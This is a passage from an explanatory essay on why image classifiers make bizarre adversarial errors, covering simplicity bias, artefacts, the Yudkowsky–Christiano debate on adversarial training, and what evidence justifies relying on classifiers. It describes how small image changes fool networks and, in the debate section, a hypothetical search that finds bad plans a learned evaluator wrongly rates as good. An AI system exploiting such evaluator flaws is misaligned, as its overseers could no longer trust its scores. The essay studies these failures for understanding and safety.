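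The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so training never rewarded the networks for copying it. The example also helps answer the objection to Marcus that the altered panda is so close to an ordinary photograph that classifying it hardly seems to require extrapolation. In binary, 15 differs from 14 only in its last digit, but that digit never varied in the training examples. A tiny change to a photograph may likewise take it outside the range of the training images. This can't explain every such error, since Ilyas and colleagues found that some of the faint patterns occur in ordinary photographs.

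Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, which he called one tool among many, and use other techniques alongside it. In later writing he has said that it works best where the stakes are low and rough results are enough, which amounts to accepting that it is reliable on average but doubting that it is more than that.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the problem as a lack of understanding, or a "barrier of meaning", a phrase she borrowed from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. She regards errors no person would make as a sign that programs process their inputs without grasping what they mean. This description fits an apple labelled "iPod", but it does little to predict which errors will occur. A lack of understanding also can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training makes some errors much rarer without giving a network any obvious new understanding of the objects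 in its images.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, thinks image networks get their power by checking in parallel for "a vast number of simple, shallow patterns", according to Fluidity's *Classifying Images* (2025), a podcast episode based on his writing. He also calls neural networks in general "unfixably unreliable".

On this view, a network with simple features can behave unreliably. A thousand patterns that may each be present or absent can occur in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits. Someone could understand every pattern separately and still be unable to predict what the network will do with a new combination.

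The experiments with BagNet and scrambled photographs support Chapman's description of older networks, though deeper ones seem to rely more on how distant parts of an image fit together. The word "unfixably" is harder to defend, because adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to more than 70%, a large but incomplete repair. Chapman also argues that people can work out what algorithm an image classifier follows. If he is right, its errors could become easier to predict, even if not rarer.

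### A preference for simple features

Chapman's account raises the question of why training would settle on shallow patterns when better ones are available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they controlled how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. Colour, for example, is a simple way to tell white swans from bears, although it fails for polar bears. Shape needs a more complicated boundary but is almost always right.

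A feature that is simple by this definition may not be simple to a person. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels counts as simple if one weighted sum can detect it.

In one dataset, each example had 50 features, any one of which could separate the two classes perfectly. One feature needed only a single cut to separate them. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. After training networks on this data, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of the simple feature among the examples, and the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling the other 49 features made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the networks learned the others and reached 100% accuracy.

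The group saw the same preference in images. They placed a handwritten digit above each CIFAR-10 picture, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard designs, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, even though GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time from the pictures alone.

More surprisingly, in another dataset the networks relied on the simple feature even though it could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. They scored about 94% to 95% on new examples, so the preference for simplicity lowered average reliability as well.

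Ignoring features also makes a network easier to fool. Suppose that 50 features each cast one vote, and that an attacker has to move an image a distance of 1 to reverse a vote. A network that counts only one vote fails at a distance of 1. If it counted all of them, the attacker would have to reverse 25 to produce a tie, which takes a distance of

√25 = 5.

Adversarial training helped somewhat in these experiments, because the networks combined more of the simple features where several were available. But they still did not use the complex ones. Combining the predictions of several networks did not solve the problem either.

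These datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues present the wider lesson as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that researchers had used partly artificial data because they lacked a rigorous general definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias, but only for networks with one layer between input and output. The bias may be less extreme in real networks. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs learned larger shapes once texture stopped predicting the label.

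Chapman's account also conflicts somewhat with Shah's results, because Chapman describes networks that check for a huge number of patterns, whereas Shah's networks relied on one. Both could be right if ordinary photographs contain a great many features that are about equally simple.

A preference for simplicity is also one of the usual explanations for why neural networks work. Many boundaries fit the training images, and a simple one is more likely to also fit new images. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews evidence that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones, then reports that this preference can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. If one group of images is more complex for a network than another, the network may do worse on that group even when both are equally common in the training data. Simple features can therefore contribute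 to average reliability while reducing it in particular cases.

### Whether the errors are artefacts

A common answer to the critics is that the networks have found patterns that people miss. In another article from 2020, Buckner distinguishes real patterns behind errors from random noise and from artefacts, which are systematic patterns that the processing creates when it interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, is not an object in the scene, but it isn't random, because a photographer can use it to work out where the sun is.

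Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Near a sudden jump in the signal, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is good evidence of where the jump is but misleading evidence of how high the signal goes. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats, but relying on it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be dangerous.

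If some adversarial examples exploit artefacts of this kind, the premise about cues is too simple, because a cue can come from the network's own processing and still carry information about the object. Whether to use such a cue depends on the purpose and on knowing where the cue comes from.

Buckner connects this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about which patterns people should expect to continue. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", so past success can't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a sense of which features are worth following. A neural network has no such history, and a useful pattern that people can't perceive may be a discovery or, like "grue", may fit past cases without being a good guide to new ones.

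Buckner proposes using triangulation to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers would train many different kinds of model and check whether the same feature appears in all of them. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which is some evidence that the patterns are real. But networks built and trained in similar ways could share an artefact, just as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares. Buckner acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which settings to vary.

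His proposal is a good reason not to dismiss what the networks have learned, but it does little to show that they are reliable today. An artefact becomes safe to use only once someone understands its origin. Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images to a setting in the network and could then reduce them, but nobody has a comparable explanation for most adversarial examples.

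### Ability and performance

Chaz Firestone, who had tested whether people can guess the labels of fooling images, questioned whether a strange error shows that an ability is missing. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his 2020 argument that performance on a task may not reflect underlying competence, because researchers often give people and machines the task in different ways. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* illustrates the distinction between performance and competence with a person who still has the ability to read but can't read a page because something blocks the view.

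Similarly, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) warns that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret such comparisons.

Removing the suspected obstacle tests this defence. Better-worded descriptions greatly reduced CLIP's errors on the apple with a paper label, so the choice of answers was part of the problem. The complete model answered "four" for the five-legged animals, although a simple classifier could detect the difference from the model's vision component. Both cases fit Firestone's distinction well.

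The panda fits this explanation less well, because the network received every pixel value exactly and had "panda" on its list of labels. Its input may have been too precise, since people can't see the small changes that misled it. But according to Buckner, removing noise or rotating the picture defeated only some of the early attacks, and researchers soon found others that survived such treatment. If nobody can find and remove the obstacle, it is hard to tell whether something hindered the network or it lacked the ability.

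Even where the defence succeeds, it rebuts only the claim that networks can't recognise objects. Reliability depends on how a network actually performs. A car that misreads a stop sign can endanger its driver even if it could have read the sign under better conditions.

### Other classifiers and brains

The argument also holds only if the errors come from something peculiar to connectionist systems. The cat and dog classifier that adds up cues suggests that they don't. Its weakness comes from relying on thousands of faint cues, and a program that computed the same sum without any units or connections would have the same weakness.

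Support vector machines make a harder test. Such a machine picks the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between itself and the training examples, and Shah and colleagues describe classifiers of this kind as inherently robust to small changes. But the widest possible gap may still be narrow. In the example with 10,000 values, the average cat lies at a distance of

0.02 × √10,000 = 2

from the boundary, while two random cats are about 141 apart. With enough training examples, a linear support vector machine would settle on almost the same boundary, because there is no better one to find.

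The theorem about errors in noise covers every kind of classifier, so it counts against blaming connectionism as such. This holds even if a critic replies that a weighted sum is just a network with one unit. The theorem doesn't show that every method is equally vulnerable, and a program with explicit rules might make fewer bizarre errors. But nobody has written rules that label photographs nearly as accurately as neural networks do, so critics can't make the comparison they need.

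Brains are also networks of connected cells that change with learning, and people recognise pandas very dependably. If brains count as connectionist systems, then not all such systems are unreliable. But artificial units are much simpler than nerve cells, and a brain has feedback connections and a moving body to learn with. The success of brains therefore gives reason to hope that some network could be reliable, but it is not evidence about any network now in use.

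### Yudkowsky and Christiano on irregular boundaries

If the errors are not inherent in connectionism, better training might remove them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about this.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, meaning inputs that look typical but get a label nobody intended. In his words, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not with any amount physically available. He admired Ian Goodfellow's work on adversarial examples enough to say he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow thought he could use it well. But he didn't expect a competitive method without squiggles to exist by the time people were trying to build human-level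 AI with machine learning.

Christiano thought it more likely that the networks were too small and had too little data. In his view, a network must be larger to label every slightly altered photograph correctly than to label most photographs correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

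They disagreed about this because of what it would mean for a powerful AI system. Suppose a network judges whether plans are good and is right about nearly every plan a person would think of. A program that searches a huge number of strange plans for the highest score may find a bad plan that the network wrongly rates as good. The evolved patterns that were classified as "starfish" are a harmless version of the same problem.

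Later results support Christiano on the direction of progress. The best results have come from the remedies he named, and the loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has nearly disappeared. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also cites as encouraging the experiments by Gaziv's group, in which changes designed to fool robust networks also altered what people reported. This suggests that some of the remaining errors occur where people's classifications change too.

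Even if enough data would make networks reliable, that much data may be out of reach in practice. The leading CIFAR-10 network of 2024 was larger than the best one of 2023 and was trained on six times as many artificial images. Its error rate under attack was 26.3%, down from 29.3%, a reduction of about a tenth. If every further sixfold increase also cut the error rate by a tenth, halving it would take more than six such increases, or roughly 130,000 times as many images. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two networks. It may also be too pessimistic, because improving the artificial images had earlier helped more than adding to their number.

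Yudkowsky's prediction had a deadline, and the evidence on timing favors him so far. Several companies now say they are trying to build human-level AI, and no competitive classifier is free of adversarial examples. Robust accuracy also measures performance only on changes within a small limit, while he was concerned with anything a powerful search could find. One reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and correct labels for the results. Neither is available when a system judges plans of an unfamiliar kind.

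Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky said how much computing power would settle their disagreement, so each can explain away the present results. A fairer test would fix the size of the network, the amount of data and the permitted changes to the images beforehand. Christiano's account better explains how robustness has improved so far, but the evidence has not refuted Yudkowsky's doubt that the improvement will extend to every input.

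### What would justify relying on a classifier

People have to decide whether to use classifiers before anyone settles that dispute. In *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), Grote, Genin and Sullivan compare the kinds of evidence that could justify relying on a system nobody fully understands.

Test accuracy has the clearest mathematical support. If the N test images are a random sample of the images the classifier will meet, and nobody used them to choose it, the chance that its test accuracy is wrong by more than δ is at most

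2 × exp(−2Nδ²).

With 10,000 test images, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than two percentage points is at most 0.07%. This holds only if the network is chosen without using the test images, a condition that is easy to break. If developers try 1,000 networks on the same images and keep the best, the limit on the chance that at least one measurement is off by that much rises to 67%, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. The formula also doesn't cover images of a different kind from those in the test.

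For other kinds of image, one needs to say which changes matter. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as relative stability under specified changes, so a classifier can be robust only to particular changes. It may be robust to fog, within some acceptable loss of accuracy, but not to stickers. According to Grote and colleagues, the acceptable loss depends on how serious the errors are. A false report of a gun, for example, is much more serious than a failed search in a photo album.

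Another approach is to rely on a good record. Durán (2023) argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that people can be justified in believing a model's output without seeing how the model computed it. He bases this justification on formal checks, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use and expert judgement. Doctors similarly use some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody knows exactly why.

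Grote and colleagues reply that a track record and expert judgement are useful only where people already know how to use such evidence well. In courts and hospitals, machine learning can disrupt established ways of using that evidence. A track record also leaves out errors that nobody notices. The Baltimore County school district could count its false alarms but had no record of how many guns the cameras had missed.

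The remaining option is to examine how the network chooses its labels. If an engineer finds that a network separates wolves from huskies by the snow, the engineer can predict its errors. But the programs that explain networks can be wrong, and different programs give conflicting explanations of the same label, so anyone who relies on one needs evidence that it is reliable too.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
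|---|---|---|
| Test on new images | Average reliability for that kind of image | Other kinds of image and very rare errors |
| Failed attacks | An upper limit on robust accuracy | Better attacks |
| Mathematical proof | Worst-case reliability within a stated limit | Changes outside the limit |
| Record of use | Average reliability in that setting | Errors that nobody notices |
| Inspection of the cues | Foreseeable errors | Whether the explanation is right |

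Philosophers have asked whether a correct label from such a system can count as knowledge. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that a method needs to be reliable only over a local range of similar cases. Whether the classifier meets this standard for the panda image depends on whether it must be right about most similar images or all of them. Almost every small random change to the image leaves the label the same, so the classifier is reliable for most nearby images, but not all. That may be enough for sorting holiday photographs, but not when an attacker will deliberately choose an image the classifier gets wrong.

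### How far the lesson extends

Bizarre errors are much older than image classifiers, and other kinds of neural networks make them too. Marcus mentions a network from the 1980s that learned the past tenses of English verbs and gave "membled" for "mail". He also cites a 2017 study of 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text. Adding one irrelevant but similar-sounding sentence lowered their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. A network that played the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

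Shortcuts should carry over most widely, because training rewards them whatever the task. A model that handles both language and pictures makes this kind of error when it says a five-legged dog has four legs.

The geometry of tiny changes applies less directly to text, because a word can't be altered as slightly as a pixel's brightness can. An attacker who may only swap words has fewer options, and people can see each swap. Long texts still allow an enormous number of combinations, so this restriction changes how one finds errors but doesn't guarantee that none exist.

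Old failures are also poor evidence of permanent limits. In 2018 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer questions like "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" Language models now answer such questions routinely. His examples still show that a model can score highly while depending on superficial cues, but each new model needs its own tests.

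Those tests have become harder to design. Grote and colleagues ask whether one can still test a model on unseen data when its developers trained it on much of the internet, or estimate its accuracy when people may use it for almost anything. Researchers can at least say what a representative test would be for a classifier of ten kinds of object, but even the average reliability of a general-purpose model has no clear meaning until someone specifies the task.
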